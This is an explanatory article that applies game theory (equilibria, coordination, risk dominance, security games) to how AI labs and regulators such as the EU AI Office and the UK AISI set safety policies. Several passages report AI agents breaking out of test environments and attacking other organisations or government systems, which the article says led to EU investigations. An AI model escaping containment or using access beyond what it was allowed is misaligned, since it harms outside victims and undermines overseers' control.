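# How AI developers and regulators choose safety policies: equilibrium and coordination

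## The lab, the regulator and the games they may be playing

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. AI companies and their regulators make decisions of this kind when they set safety policies. A company deciding whether to share its test results has to guess what regulators will do with them, and regulators planning inspections have to guess what companies will volunteer.

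The two main parties are a lab and a regulator. A lab is a company that develops frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. A regulator is any body that oversees a lab, with or without legal powers. In *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022) say that AI firms try to maximise the return from commercialising the technology, while regulators try to limit its risks and still encourage innovation. These aims differ but are not opposites, which causes most of the difficulty of the subject.

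### The players and their policies

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the clearest example of a regulator with legal powers. It oversees companies that provide general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce their duties. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the office may request information, request access to a model in order to evaluate it, require a company to reduce a risk, fine it up to 3% of its global annual turnover, or have it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) notes that access can extend to source code, but finds the office badly short of staff for the job. The heaviest duties fall on companies whose models the law presumes to carry "systemic risk",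 which are those trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). These companies must evaluate the models and report serious incidents, among other things, according to guidance carried by PPC Land (2025).

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government, now part of the Cabinet Office. It says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and access to leading models before their release. Labs give this access voluntarily. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will see new models, hear of incidents, or get any action when it disagrees with a company about a model's safety. AISI still counts as a regulator in the broad sense used here,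 because it oversees labs. But its position can be precarious. In autumn 2026 there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. The British government then confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

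A safety policy is a player's strategy, meaning its plan for what it will do about testing, disclosure, inspection or enforcement in each situation it may face. A lab's policy covers, for example, whether it reports an incident when no law requires it to, and whether it delays a release after a worrying test. The AI Office's policy covers when to talk to a lab, when to send it a formal request and when to fine it. AISI's policy covers which tests to run and how much to reveal. When AISI was new, techUK (2024) reported that the institute would publish only selected results and would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation.

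A policy includes what an actor would do in situations that haven't arisen, as well as the actions others can observe. Suppose that two regulators have each gone a year without fining anybody, and that no lab hid an incident in that time. One regulator would have fined a lab for hiding an incident, and the other would not. They have different policies despite their identical records, and a lab deciding whether to hide an incident cares about the policy.

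### Shared and conflicting interests

Both sides want to avoid a disaster. Developers told the Commons committee that they would not release unsafe models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The same hearings showed that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, so developers and regulators can share this aim and still disagree considerably about a particular model.

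Wasted inspections also hurt both sides. When an understaffed office inspects a careful lab, it has fewer people left to inspect a careless one, and the careful lab has to take engineers off other work to answer questions. Public trust is a third common interest. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that AI will not spread through the British economy if people do not trust it, and that recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems have already done damage.

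The lab and the regulator conflict over cost, delay and secrecy. Safety testing costs the lab money, while much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. Delay matters because labs race one another. The EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October 2026 that competition was tough and that there was a clear danger that companies would release products they had not tested enough, as cash.ch reported in *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The regulator would like to see information the lab wants to keep secret, such as source code or a list of its model's weaknesses, but once the lab hands it over, it can no longer control who reads it or how an enforcement lawyer uses it.

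### The vocabulary of games

A payoff is a number that measures how much a player likes an outcome, counting everything the player cares about, such as money, reputation, lives and time. A player's best response is the policy that gives it the highest payoff against a given policy of the other side. One policy strictly dominates another if it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the other side does. A player that understands its interests has no reason to use a dominated policy.

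An equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither side gains by changing its own alone. In symbols, write u_L(s, t) for the lab's payoff when the lab follows policy s and the regulator follows policy t, and u_R(s, t) for the regulator's. The pair (s\*, t\*) is an equilibrium if

- u_L(s\*, t\*) ≥ u_L(s, t\*) for every policy s that the lab could adopt, and
- u_R(s\*, t\*) ≥ u_R(s\*, t) for every policy t that the regulator could adopt.

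Each policy is then a best response to the other. The definition excludes only outcomes in which one side would do better by changing its policy alone, so an equilibrium need not be good for anyone.

A mixed strategy is a policy that chooses among actions with set probabilities. For example, a tax office uses a mixed strategy when it audits one in twenty returns at random. Players then evaluate strategies by their expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by the probabilities. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, now called a Nash equilibrium, if players can use mixed strategies.

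Games also differ in how far the players' interests agree. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's equal loss, as in a penalty kick. In a common-interest game, the players rank the outcomes identically, as when a phone call drops and both people want exactly one of them to ring back but don't mind which. In a mixed-motive game, their interests partly agree and partly conflict, as when a buyer and a seller both want the house sold but disagree about the price. A lab and its regulator are in a mixed-motive game if the account above is roughly right. Zhang and colleagues use the wider label "general-sum" for games in which the two sides' objectives need not be opposite.

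### Game 1

A small game can capture the main features of this interaction. The lab and the regulator each choose between two policies. Under Open, the lab shares its test results and incidents with the regulator. Under Minimal, it does only what the law requires, which for the largest models in the EU already includes evaluations and incident reports. Under Flexible, the regulator accepts the lab's own safety framework and treats self-reported problems leniently. Under Strict, it sets prescriptive rules and carries out intrusive inspections.

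Real regulators do some of both Flexible and Strict. The EU has a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and the European Commission says companies that sign it will have less administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. PYMNTS reported that the Commission may also take commitments under the code into account "favourably" when it sets a fine. This is close to Flexible, although the labs share one code rather than each having its own. A demand for source code, with a fine for refusal, is close to Strict. AISI cannot play Strict in this sense. Its nearest option is an unfavourable finding, which it can publish or take to ministers.

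In the table, the lab's payoff comes first and the regulator's second.

| Game 1 | Regulator: Flexible | Regulator: Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Lab: Open | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Lab: Minimal | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and a 4 for the lab can't be compared with a 4 for the regulator. They represent roughly the following story.

If the lab is Open and the regulator is Flexible, the lab gets legal certainty and useful outside criticism, and the regulator sees the evidence without needing many inspectors. Both get 4. If the lab is Open and the regulator is Strict, the lab pays for both disclosure and inspections, and its own reports give the inspectors leads, so it gets 0. The regulator gets 2 because it is well informed but has used its staff to inspect a lab that was already telling it what it needed to know. If the lab is Minimal and the regulator is Flexible,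 the lab keeps its secrets and saves time but misses out on the certainty and trust that openness would have earned, so it gets 3. The regulator gets 0, its worst outcome, because it has been lenient towards a lab it knows little about. If the lab is Minimal and the regulator is Strict, the lab is guarded, the regulator investigates, and both bear the expense, so each gets 2.

To find the equilibria, take each cell in turn and ask whether either side would gain by moving alone.

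- Open/Flexible: the lab would fall from 4 to 3 by switching to Minimal, and the regulator from 4 to 2 by switching to Strict. Neither moves, so this is an equilibrium.
- Open/Strict: the lab would rise from 0 to 2 by switching to Minimal, and the regulator from 2 to 4 by switching to Flexible. This is not an equilibrium.
- Minimal/Flexible: the lab would rise from 3 to 4 by switching to Open, and the regulator from 0 to 2 by switching to Strict. This is not an equilibrium either.
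- Minimal/Strict: the lab would fall from 2 to 0 by switching to Open, and the regulator from 2 to 0 by switching to Flexible. Neither moves, and this is an equilibrium too.

So Game 1 has two equilibria in which nobody randomises, one cooperative and one guarded. It also has a third, in mixed strategies, where the lab plays Open half the time and the regulator plays Flexible two-thirds of the time. The four checks above depend only on the order of each side's own payoffs, so the same two cells would pass if the lab's 4 were 400.

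Both sides prefer Open/Flexible to Minimal/Strict, but Minimal/Strict is still a stable equilibrium. A lab that expects inspectors to use its disclosures against it does best by disclosing little, and a regulator that expects little disclosure does best by inspecting strictly, so each side's choice confirms the other's expectation. Their preferences conflict when the lab plays Minimal, because the lab then wants the regulator to play Flexible, while the regulator prefers to play Strict.

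The AI Office's first months of enforcement resemble several of these cells. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, calls the office's supervision before August 2026 "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The first formal requests for information followed in late August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the office's informal dialogues, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. This firmness towards companies that had not engaged fits Minimal/Strict reasonably well.

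The case of OpenAI and Anthropic is harder to classify. Both disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations. In December 2026 Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against them. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The story doesn't establish that openness leads to the cell worth 0, since the hacks had outside victims and the companies may have had little choice about disclosing them. But labs could easily draw that conclusion, and those that do will be more inclined to play Minimal.

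### Game 2

Suppose the lab's payoff from disclosing little to a lenient regulator is 5 instead of 3, with the other payoffs unchanged. This could happen if a rival is about to release a competing model and the lab values the weeks saved more than the regulator's goodwill.

| Game 2 | Regulator: Flexible | Regulator: Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Lab: Open | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Lab: Minimal | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

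Minimal now strictly dominates Open, because the lab gets 5 rather than 4 against Flexible and 2 rather than 0 against Strict. The regulator therefore expects the lab to play Minimal and chooses Strict, which gives it 2, over Flexible, which gives it 0. Minimal/Strict is the only equilibrium left, even when mixed strategies are allowed, because the lab would never give Open any weight.

Both sides get 2, although another cell in the table would give each of them 4. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each have a dominant strategy and both end up worse off than if neither had followed it. Here, though, only the lab would gain by departing from the better outcome. The regulator would prefer to stay Flexible if it could count on the lab to choose Open. A promise from the lab does not help by itself, because if the regulator believed it, the lab would do best by breaking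 it.

The game depends on whether exploiting a lenient regulator is worth more or less to the lab than 4, its payoff from dealing openly with one. The cooperative equilibrium exists if exploitation is worth less, and disappears if it is worth more. Nobody can tell from a balance sheet which side of that line a real lab is on, and it probably varies from lab to lab. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI all signed the EU's code, while Meta declined, even though Christoph notes that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information. Signing is not the same as playing Open, but the split does suggest that labs facing the same regulator value its goodwill differently.

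In Game 2 each side can work out the other's policy from the table. In Game 1 it cannot, because two pairs of policies are equilibria. Suppose the lab plays Open, expecting the cooperative equilibrium, and the regulator plays Strict, expecting the guarded one. Each follows an equilibrium policy, but the result, Open/Strict, is not an equilibrium and is the lab's worst outcome. This kind of mismatch does no harm in zero-sum games, where, unlike in Game 1, the equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that any equilibrium policy of one side forms an equilibrium with any of the other's. This raises the questions of whether a lab and a regulator must settle on the same equilibrium and, if so, how they come to choose it.

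## When each side can choose without knowing the other's plan

In a zero-sum game, neither player needs to know which equilibrium the other has in mind. Suppose a regulator takes a lab to court and the only thing at stake is the size of the fine, which the regulator wants to raise and the lab wants to lower. The regulator can bring one of three charges, and the lab can prepare one of three defences. The table gives the fine for each combination in millions of euros.

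| Fine (€ million) | Regulator: charge A | Regulator: charge B | Regulator: charge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab: defence X | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Lab: defence Y | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| Lab: defence Z | 10 | 5 | 10 |

X/A, X/C, Z/A and Z/C are all equilibria. The fine is 10 in each, and neither side can move it in its own favour by changing only its own choice. The lab might expect X/A and prepare defence X, while the regulator expects Z/C and brings charge C. Both would have guessed wrong, but they would end up at X/C, which is also an equilibrium with a fine of 10. In Game 1, the same sort of wrong guess gave the lab its worst outcome.

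### Why zero-sum equilibria are interchangeable

The proof uses only the definition of an equilibrium. Let f(s, t) be the fine when the lab follows policy s and the regulator follows policy t, or the expected fine if either randomises. Suppose that (s, t) and (s′, t′) are both equilibria.

1. f(s, t) ≤ f(s′, t), because s is the lab's best response to t, so switching to s′ cannot lower the fine.
2. f(s′, t) ≤ f(s′, t′), because t′ is the regulator's best response to s′, so switching to t cannot raise the fine.
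3. The same reasoning with the two equilibria swapped gives f(s′, t′) ≤ f(s, t′) ≤ f(s, t).
4. The inequalities now run in a circle, so all four numbers are equal.

The two equilibria therefore result in the same fine. The pair (s′, t) is also an equilibrium. If the regulator chooses t, the lab cannot get the fine below f(s, t), and s′ results in exactly that fine. If the lab chooses s′, the regulator cannot get the fine above f(s′, t′), and t results in exactly that fine. The same argument shows that (s, t′) is an equilibrium.

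A cautious player can pick the policy whose worst possible result is least bad, which game theorists call a maximin policy. In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium policy is maximin. Let v be the equilibrium fine, which is 10 here. The lab's equilibrium policy keeps the fine at or below v whatever the regulator does. No other policy can guarantee the lab a lower fine, because the regulator's equilibrium policy results in a fine of at least v whatever the lab does.

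Conversely, if both sides play maximin policies, the fine is exactly v and neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem shows that every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a v if the players can randomise. So each side can work out its safest policy from the table and play it. It may still gain by considering the other side's possible mistakes. For example, charges A and C are equally safe for the regulator, but if the lab mistakenly chooses defence Y, charge A brings in 40 and charge C only 20.

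Caution lowers payoffs much more in Game 1. The lab's maximin policy there is Minimal, which guarantees it 2, while Open could leave it with 0. The regulator's maximin policy is Strict for the same reason. If both choose their maximin policies, they reach the guarded equilibrium and get 2 each instead of 4.

The theorem also requires that the game have only two players. In *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, Cai, Candogan and colleagues studied a many-player version of zero-sum games and found that equilibria need not be interchangeable or give each player the same payoff, and that equilibrium strategies need not be maximin. A dispute over money between a regulator and two labs might therefore lack these properties, even if every euro that one party lost went to another.

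### Strictly competitive games

Few real conflicts are exactly zero-sum, but the theorem extends to all strictly competitive games. In these games, whenever one player prefers P to Q, the other prefers Q to P, and whenever one is indifferent, so is the other, including when P and Q result from mixed strategies. Robert Aumann claimed in 1961 that these games are equivalent to zero-sum games (Heyman and Gupta, 2019, *On the Computation of Strategically Equivalent Rank-0 Games*), and other writers repeated the claim for decades. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009) could find no proof of it, so they supplied two in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, one combinatorial and one algebraic.

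They showed that every strictly competitive game is an affine transformation of a zero-sum game, which means one can turn the first into the second by multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant. If the lab in the court case counted every euro of the fine as two because of the damage to its reputation, the payoffs would no longer sum to zero, but the four equilibria would not change. The essay *zero sum is a misnomer* points out that the outcomes of such a game all lie on a downward-sloping straight line on a graph with one player's payoff on each axis.

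Changes of this kind preserve equilibria because they preserve best responses. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, gives the example of a player whose payoffs are in dollars. Multiplying all her payoffs by five doesn't change her best responses. Neither does giving her an extra 10 dollars whenever her opponent plays his third strategy, because she gets that money whatever she does.

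Equilibria of strictly competitive games are therefore interchangeable. The result about caution also carries over. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) states as a theorem that every equilibrium policy in such a game is maximin and gives each player exactly the payoff that player could have guaranteed itself.

Game 1 is not strictly competitive, because both sides prefer Open/Flexible to Minimal/Strict. A game is also not strictly competitive if the lab and the regulator want to avoid the same disaster and some pair of policies makes that disaster less likely without requiring either side to give up too much.

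### A gap in the argument for coordination

It is tempting to go from here straight to the conclusion that labs and regulators have to coordinate:

1. The interests of a lab and its regulator are not strictly opposed.
2. Outside strictly competitive games, equilibria need not be interchangeable.
3. Therefore the lab and the regulator must coordinate on one equilibrium.

The conclusion does not follow, even if both premises are true. Saying that equilibria "need not be" interchangeable means only that in some games they are not. Game 1 is one of these, but there may be many mixed-motive games whose equilibria are interchangeable.

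A valid argument would need the stronger premise that the game between this lab and this regulator has at least two equilibria, and that at least one pairing of the lab's policy from one equilibrium with the regulator's policy from another is not an equilibrium. Whether that is true depends on the payoffs, and knowing that the two sides' interests are mixed is not enough to determine it.

The simplest counterexamples are games with a single equilibrium. Game 2 has mixed motives, but Minimal/Strict is its only equilibrium, so there is no other equilibrium to recombine it with. Both sides would prefer a different outcome, but because they have only one equilibrium to agree on, they would have to change the payoffs or the rules of the game to get one.

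Interchangeability can also hold in games with several equilibria. It always holds in unilaterally competitive games, which Kats and Thisse defined in 1992. In these games, when only one player changes its strategy, its payoff rises if and only if the other player's falls. If one payoff stays the same, so does the other. Both players can still gain when both change strategies at once.

The prisoner's dilemma is an example. Suppose two rival labs each get 3 if both test carefully and 1 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Rushing always helps the lab that does it and hurts the other, so the game is unilaterally competitive. But both labs do better when both test carefully than when both rush, so it is not strictly competitive.

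According to Heyman and Gupta, Kats and Thisse showed that in two-player games of this class, all equilibria are interchangeable and each player's payoff is the same in all of them. The proof for zero-sum games explains why. Each of its inequalities compares two outcomes that differ only in one side's policy, so the proof requires only that the players' interests conflict over such changes.

Game 1 fails this condition. If the lab chooses Open and the regulator moves from Strict to Flexible, the regulator's payoff rises from 2 to 4 and the lab's from 0 to 4. Game 2 has the same two cells, so it also fails.

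Moulin and Vial defined another class in 1978, the strategically zero-sum games. A game belongs to it if, after multiplying each player's payoffs by some positive number, the sum of the two payoffs in every cell equals one amount that depends only on the first player's choice plus another that depends only on the second player's. As with Tewolde's 10 dollars, a player can ignore any amount that depends only on the other side's choice. Subtracting these amounts from both players' payoffs leaves a zero-sum game with the same equilibria.

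The court case can also illustrate this. Suppose that defence Z obliges the lab to publish its safety records, which the regulator values at 5 whichever charge it brings. Suppose also that charge C spares the lab some bad publicity, which is worth 3 to the lab whichever defence it chooses. At X/A the lab gets −10 and the regulator gets 10. At Z/C the lab gets −7 and the regulator gets 15, so both prefer Z/C.

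The same four cells are equilibria, because neither side can affect its own bonus. The lab and the regulator could therefore gain from talking if it moved them from X/A to Z/C. But even if they never talk, the result is always an equilibrium as long as each plays its part of any of the four.

In Game 1, the lab gains 1 by moving from Minimal to Open if the regulator is Flexible and loses 2 if the regulator is Strict, a difference of 3. The regulator gains 2 by moving from Strict to Flexible if the lab is Open and loses 2 if the lab is Minimal, a difference of 4. A game with two policies on each side is strategically zero-sum only if these two differences have opposite signs or are both zero. Here both are positive because openness makes flexibility more attractive and vice versa, so Game 1 is not strategically zero-sum.

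Game 2 is not strategically zero-sum either, because the differences are 1 and 4. But it has only one equilibrium, so interchangeability holds trivially. Failing the test therefore does not prove that a coordination problem exists.

### Security games

A security game describes a defender who has too few guards for the places that need them. Police at Los Angeles airport and the US Federal Air Marshals have used software built on such games to plan their patrols. Although these games are generally not zero-sum, *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) proved that their equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that the defender's strategy from one equilibrium and the attacker's strategy from another also form an equilibrium.

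In the basic model, the attacker picks one target and the defender decides which targets to cover. Each player's payoff depends only on which target is attacked and whether it is covered. Korzhyk and colleagues assume that covering the attacked target i always makes the defender better off, by an amount D_i, and the attacker worse off, by an amount A_i. D_i and A_i can differ, and the two sides need not rank the targets in opposite orders. For example, an attacker may care about a target's propaganda value or the cost of reaching it, which matter little to the defender.

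Some of these games belong to neither of the wider classes described above. In one example, the attacker can make both sides better off by switching to a different target, which is impossible in a unilaterally competitive game. Another example, with three targets, is not strategically zero-sum.

The proof works by pairing each security game with a zero-sum game.

1. Suppose the attacker hits target i with probability a_i. If the defender switches from a plan that covers target i with probability c′_i to one that covers it with probability c_i, the defender gains the sum over all targets of a_i(c_i − c′_i)D_i.
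2. Now construct a zero-sum game in which the attacker's payoffs are the same and the defender's are their exact negatives. If the attacker hits target i with probability b_i, the defender's gain from the same switch is the sum of b_i(c_i − c′_i)A_i.
3. Choose each b_i in proportion to a_iD_i/A_i. The gain in the zero-sum game is then a positive multiple of the gain in the security game, so the defender ranks all its plans in the same order in both.
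4. The attacker's payoffs are identical in the two games, and the new probabilities put weight on the same targets as the old ones. If the old mix was a best response to some plan, the new one is too, and vice versa.

Every equilibrium of the security game thus corresponds to an equilibrium of the zero-sum game with the same coverage plan. In the zero-sum game, pairing one side's strategy from one equilibrium with the other side's strategy from another also gives an equilibrium, so the same is true in the security game.

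Other features of zero-sum games no longer hold. In the three-target example, the defender has one guard. The attacker gets 1 for hitting any unguarded target and 0 for hitting any guarded one. The defender gets 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker at target 1, 2 or 3 respectively, and 0 otherwise.

The defender's minimax plan, which minimizes the attacker's best payoff, covers each target with probability 1/3. The maximin plan, which maximizes the defender's guaranteed payoff, covers the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. It guarantees an expected payoff of 6/11 whichever target the attacker chooses, because 6/11 × 1, 3/11 × 2 and 2/11 × 3 all equal 6/11.

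In a zero-sum game the two plans would be the same, but here only the minimax plan belongs to an equilibrium. If the defender used the maximin plan, the attacker would go to target 3, which is guarded least often, and the defender would then want to move the guard there. But the minimax plan isn't safe, because an attacker who always went to target 1 would hold the defender to 1/3. So in a security game the defender doesn't need to know which equilibrium the attacker is playing, but it can't find its equilibrium plan by choosing the safest one.

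The defender's payoff can also differ between equilibria. In a two-target example from Korzhyk and colleagues, the defender always guards target 1 in equilibrium, and the attacker is indifferent between the targets. The defender gets 1 if the attacker always chooses target 1, and 2/3 if the attacker chooses it two-thirds of the time. The attacker's payoff is the same in every equilibrium.

Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2011), in *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources*, proved that the equilibria are still interchangeable when an attacker can hit several targets at once. However, the best plan to announce in advance, known as a Stackelberg strategy, may not be an equilibrium plan when there are two attacks, as it is when there is only one and the guards can cover fewer targets than their full round if necessary.

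Korzhyk and colleagues illustrate this with three targets and one guard. The defender loses 11 if target 1 is attacked unguarded and 10 if it is attacked guarded. For either of the other targets, the loss is 3 if unguarded and nothing if guarded. When the two sides choose at the same time, guarding target 1 reduces the loss there by only 1, so the defender leaves it open and the attacker hits it every time. If the attacker could see the plan in advance, the defender would guard target 1 two-thirds of the time to steer the attacker elsewhere, and the defender's expected loss would be 5 instead of 12.5. A defender who doesn't know whether the attacker can see the plan therefore faces a hard choice, though not one between equilibria.

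*Catcher-Evader Games* (2016) also proves interchangeability for a broader family of games, including some security games in which the defender is unsure what the attacker wants.

### Audits as a security game

A regulator with few inspectors and a lab with many activities are rather like a defender and an attacker. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes security games as a framework for overseeing AI. In one application, an auditing organisation divides a limited number of reviewers among fields such as coding, medicine and law, while an adversary looks for the field with the weakest checks.

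They have not tested the idea, and they list estimating payoffs as an open problem. Their attackers are also usually malicious users, people who corrupt training data, or the worst failure that could happen, rather than labs, and the lab may well be the defender.

When the model is applied to a lab and its regulator, the targets are the lab's activities, such as cybersecurity, incident reporting and the testing of new models. An attack is a breach of the rules in one of these activities, and coverage is an audit of it. If a lab wants to hide a breach, an audit of that activity helps the regulator and hurts the lab, so the model's central assumption is reasonable. The regulator can then choose an equilibrium plan without guessing which equilibrium the lab expects.

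With the payoffs from the three-target example, the regulator would audit the three activities equally often, even though it cares three times as much about catching a breach in the third as in the first. The lab is equally tempted by all three, so any uneven plan would make it easier for the lab to break the rules in whichever activity is audited least. The regulator needs to know what tempts the lab, which may be harder to find out than what worries the regulator.

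The model leaves out the burden an audit places on a lab that has done nothing wrong in the audited activity. This omission doesn't change the lab's best responses if each audit takes the same amount of engineers' time whether or not the lab is breaking a rule, because the burden then depends only on the regulator's choice.

The assumption fails when a lab wants the regulator to check what it is doing. A good evaluation can reassure customers, provide some legal certainty or find a flaw before a release. Labs voluntarily give AISI access to their models, which suggests that not every check hurts them, although political pressure may explain part of it. For such an activity, A_i is negative, and the pairing with a zero-sum game no longer works because it would require negative probabilities.

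Suppose a lab can submit one of two new models for evaluation next month, and the regulator's only test team must start preparing for one of them now. If they pick the same model, the lab gets a useful evaluation and the regulator gets useful evidence, worth 1 to each. Otherwise both get 0. It is an equilibrium for both to choose the first model, and also for both to choose the second. If the lab follows one of these equilibria and the regulator follows the other, the test team prepares for the wrong model, and the outcome is not an equilibrium.

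A lab's desire for audits does not always create this problem. Some labs may welcome an audit only when they are obeying the rules, while the regulator gains most from auditing labs that are breaking them. More audits then make compliance more attractive to the lab, and greater compliance makes audits less attractive to the regulator. Because these effects have opposite signs, a game with two policies on each side is strategically zero-sum and its equilibria are interchangeable. The audit game, in which the lab complies or violates and the regulator audits or does not, has this structure and only one equilibrium. In the example of the two models, by contrast, the regulator gains most from testing the model that the lab wants it to test.

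## When the two policies must match

In Game 1, the lab and the regulator can fail to coordinate in the same way as the lab and the test team that prepare for different models. If each chooses its policy from a different equilibrium, they end up either at Open/Strict, where the lab gets 0 and the regulator gets 2, or at Minimal/Flexible, where the lab gets 3 and the regulator gets 0. Neither pair is an equilibrium.

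Both mistakes hurt the side that expected cooperation. A lab that opens its files to a strict regulator gets 0 instead of the 2 it could have had by staying guarded, and the same is true of a regulator that is lenient towards a secretive lab. The more suspicious side does at least as well as it would in the guarded equilibrium. Before risking cooperation, each side therefore has to judge how likely the other is to cooperate.

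### How sure each side has to be

Let q be the probability that the regulator plays Flexible. The lab's average payoff from Open is 4q, because it gets 4 if the regulator plays Flexible and nothing otherwise. Its average payoff from Minimal is 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q. The two are equal when q = 2/3. Let p be the probability that the lab plays Open. The regulator's average payoff from Flexible is 4p, and its payoff from Strict is 2 whatever the lab does, so these are equal when p = 1/2.

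These two probabilities are the mixed equilibrium of Game 1. Each side is then indifferent between its two policies, so neither can gain by changing. The lab's average payoff is 8/3 (about 2.67), the regulator's is 2, and their policies clash half the time.

Hardly anyone would adopt this equilibrium on purpose, and it is unstable. If the lab comes to believe that the chance of Flexible is 70% rather than 67%, it should always play Open, and a regulator that notices this will always play Flexible. The two fractions are more useful as thresholds. The lab should play Open only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the regulator will play Flexible, and the regulator should play Flexible only if it thinks the lab is more likely than not to play Open.

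### The better equilibrium and the safer one

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways of comparing equilibria in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it is better for both players than the other equilibria. It is risk-dominant if it is the safer choice when each player is unsure what the other will do. In a game like this one, where each player has two policies, the test for risk dominance multiplies, for each equilibrium, the losses each player would suffer by switching policy while the other does not. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant.

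| Equilibrium of Game 1 | Lab's loss from leaving | Regulator's loss from leaving | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open/Flexible | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 2 |
| Minimal/Strict | 2 − 0 = 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 4 |

So Open/Flexible is payoff-dominant, but Minimal/Strict is risk-dominant. Caution selects the equilibrium that is worse for both.

The thresholds lead to the same answer, because the guarded equilibrium requires less combined confidence than the cooperative one. To cooperate, the lab must be two-thirds sure that the regulator will cooperate, and the regulator must be half sure that the lab will, for a total of 7/6. To stay guarded, the lab need only be one-third sure that the regulator will be Strict, and the regulator half sure that the lab will be Minimal, for a total of 5/6.

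Harsanyi and Selten, who created the theory, thought that players should follow payoff dominance where it conflicts with risk dominance, but Harsanyi later came to favour risk dominance. His change of mind suggests that reasoning alone does not settle which criterion to follow.

The products can also be used to identify reforms that would help. Suppose the regulator adopts a rule against fining a lab based on its own disclosures, and this raises the lab's payoff at Open/Strict from 0 to 1.5. The lab's loss from leaving Minimal/Strict drops to 0.5, and the product for that equilibrium drops from 4 to 1. Open/Flexible is then the safer equilibrium as well as the better one, and the lab does best by choosing Open if it thinks the chance that the regulator will be Flexible is above one-third. The rule doesn't change either side's payoff when both cooperate.

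Experiments support the worry about caution, at least in groups. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) used a "minimum effort" game in which each member of a group picks a level of effort. Everyone benefits when the lowest effort in the group rises, and any effort above that minimum is wasted. Any level of effort is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and the highest is best for all. Fatas, Neugebauer and Perote (2004) report that Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil thought, based on seven independent observations, that groups were extremely unlikely to settle on that best equilibrium. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, attributed the pattern to strategic uncertainty, meaning the players' doubts about what the others would do. He found that the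 standard theoretical arguments for ruling out equilibria did not explain it.

Seven observations is a small sample, and some economists have since argued that this sort of failure is the exception. Coordination is also harder in larger groups. Suppose each person independently has a 90% chance of choosing high effort. Someone with a single partner can be 90% sure that high effort will pay off, but someone in a group of 15 can be only 23% sure, because all 14 others have to choose it. A lab and a regulator are only two parties, so they should find it easier to cooperate than these groups did, although their stakes are higher and they can't try again after losing a few cents.

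### Disagreement about which standard to adopt

In Game 1 the two sides agree about which equilibrium is better, but in other cases they often won't. Suppose there are two safety standards, A and B, and an evaluation is useful only if the lab runs it and the regulator reads it under the same standard. Standard A fits the lab's existing tests, and standard B fits the regulator's existing forms.

| Game 3 | Regulator: A | Regulator: B |
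|---|---|---|
| Lab: A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Lab: B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both A/A and B/B are equilibria. Neither is payoff-dominant, because the lab prefers A/A and the regulator prefers B/B. Neither is risk-dominant, because the product of the losses is 6 in both cases. Economists call this structure the Battle of the Sexes, after an example of a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different activities.

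The game again has a mixed equilibrium. The lab is indifferent between A and B when the regulator chooses A with probability 2/5, because its expected payoff is then 3 × 2/5 = 1.2 from A and 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 from B. By symmetry, the lab chooses A with probability 3/5. They match on A with probability 3/5 × 2/5 and on B with probability 2/5 × 3/5, for a total of 48%. They mismatch the other 52% of the time, and the lab and the regulator each have an expected payoff of 1.2.

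That is less than the 2 that either side would get by giving way. But each has a reason to hold out, because it gets 3 if the other gives way first. If one side could move first and let the other see its choice, it could settle the matter.

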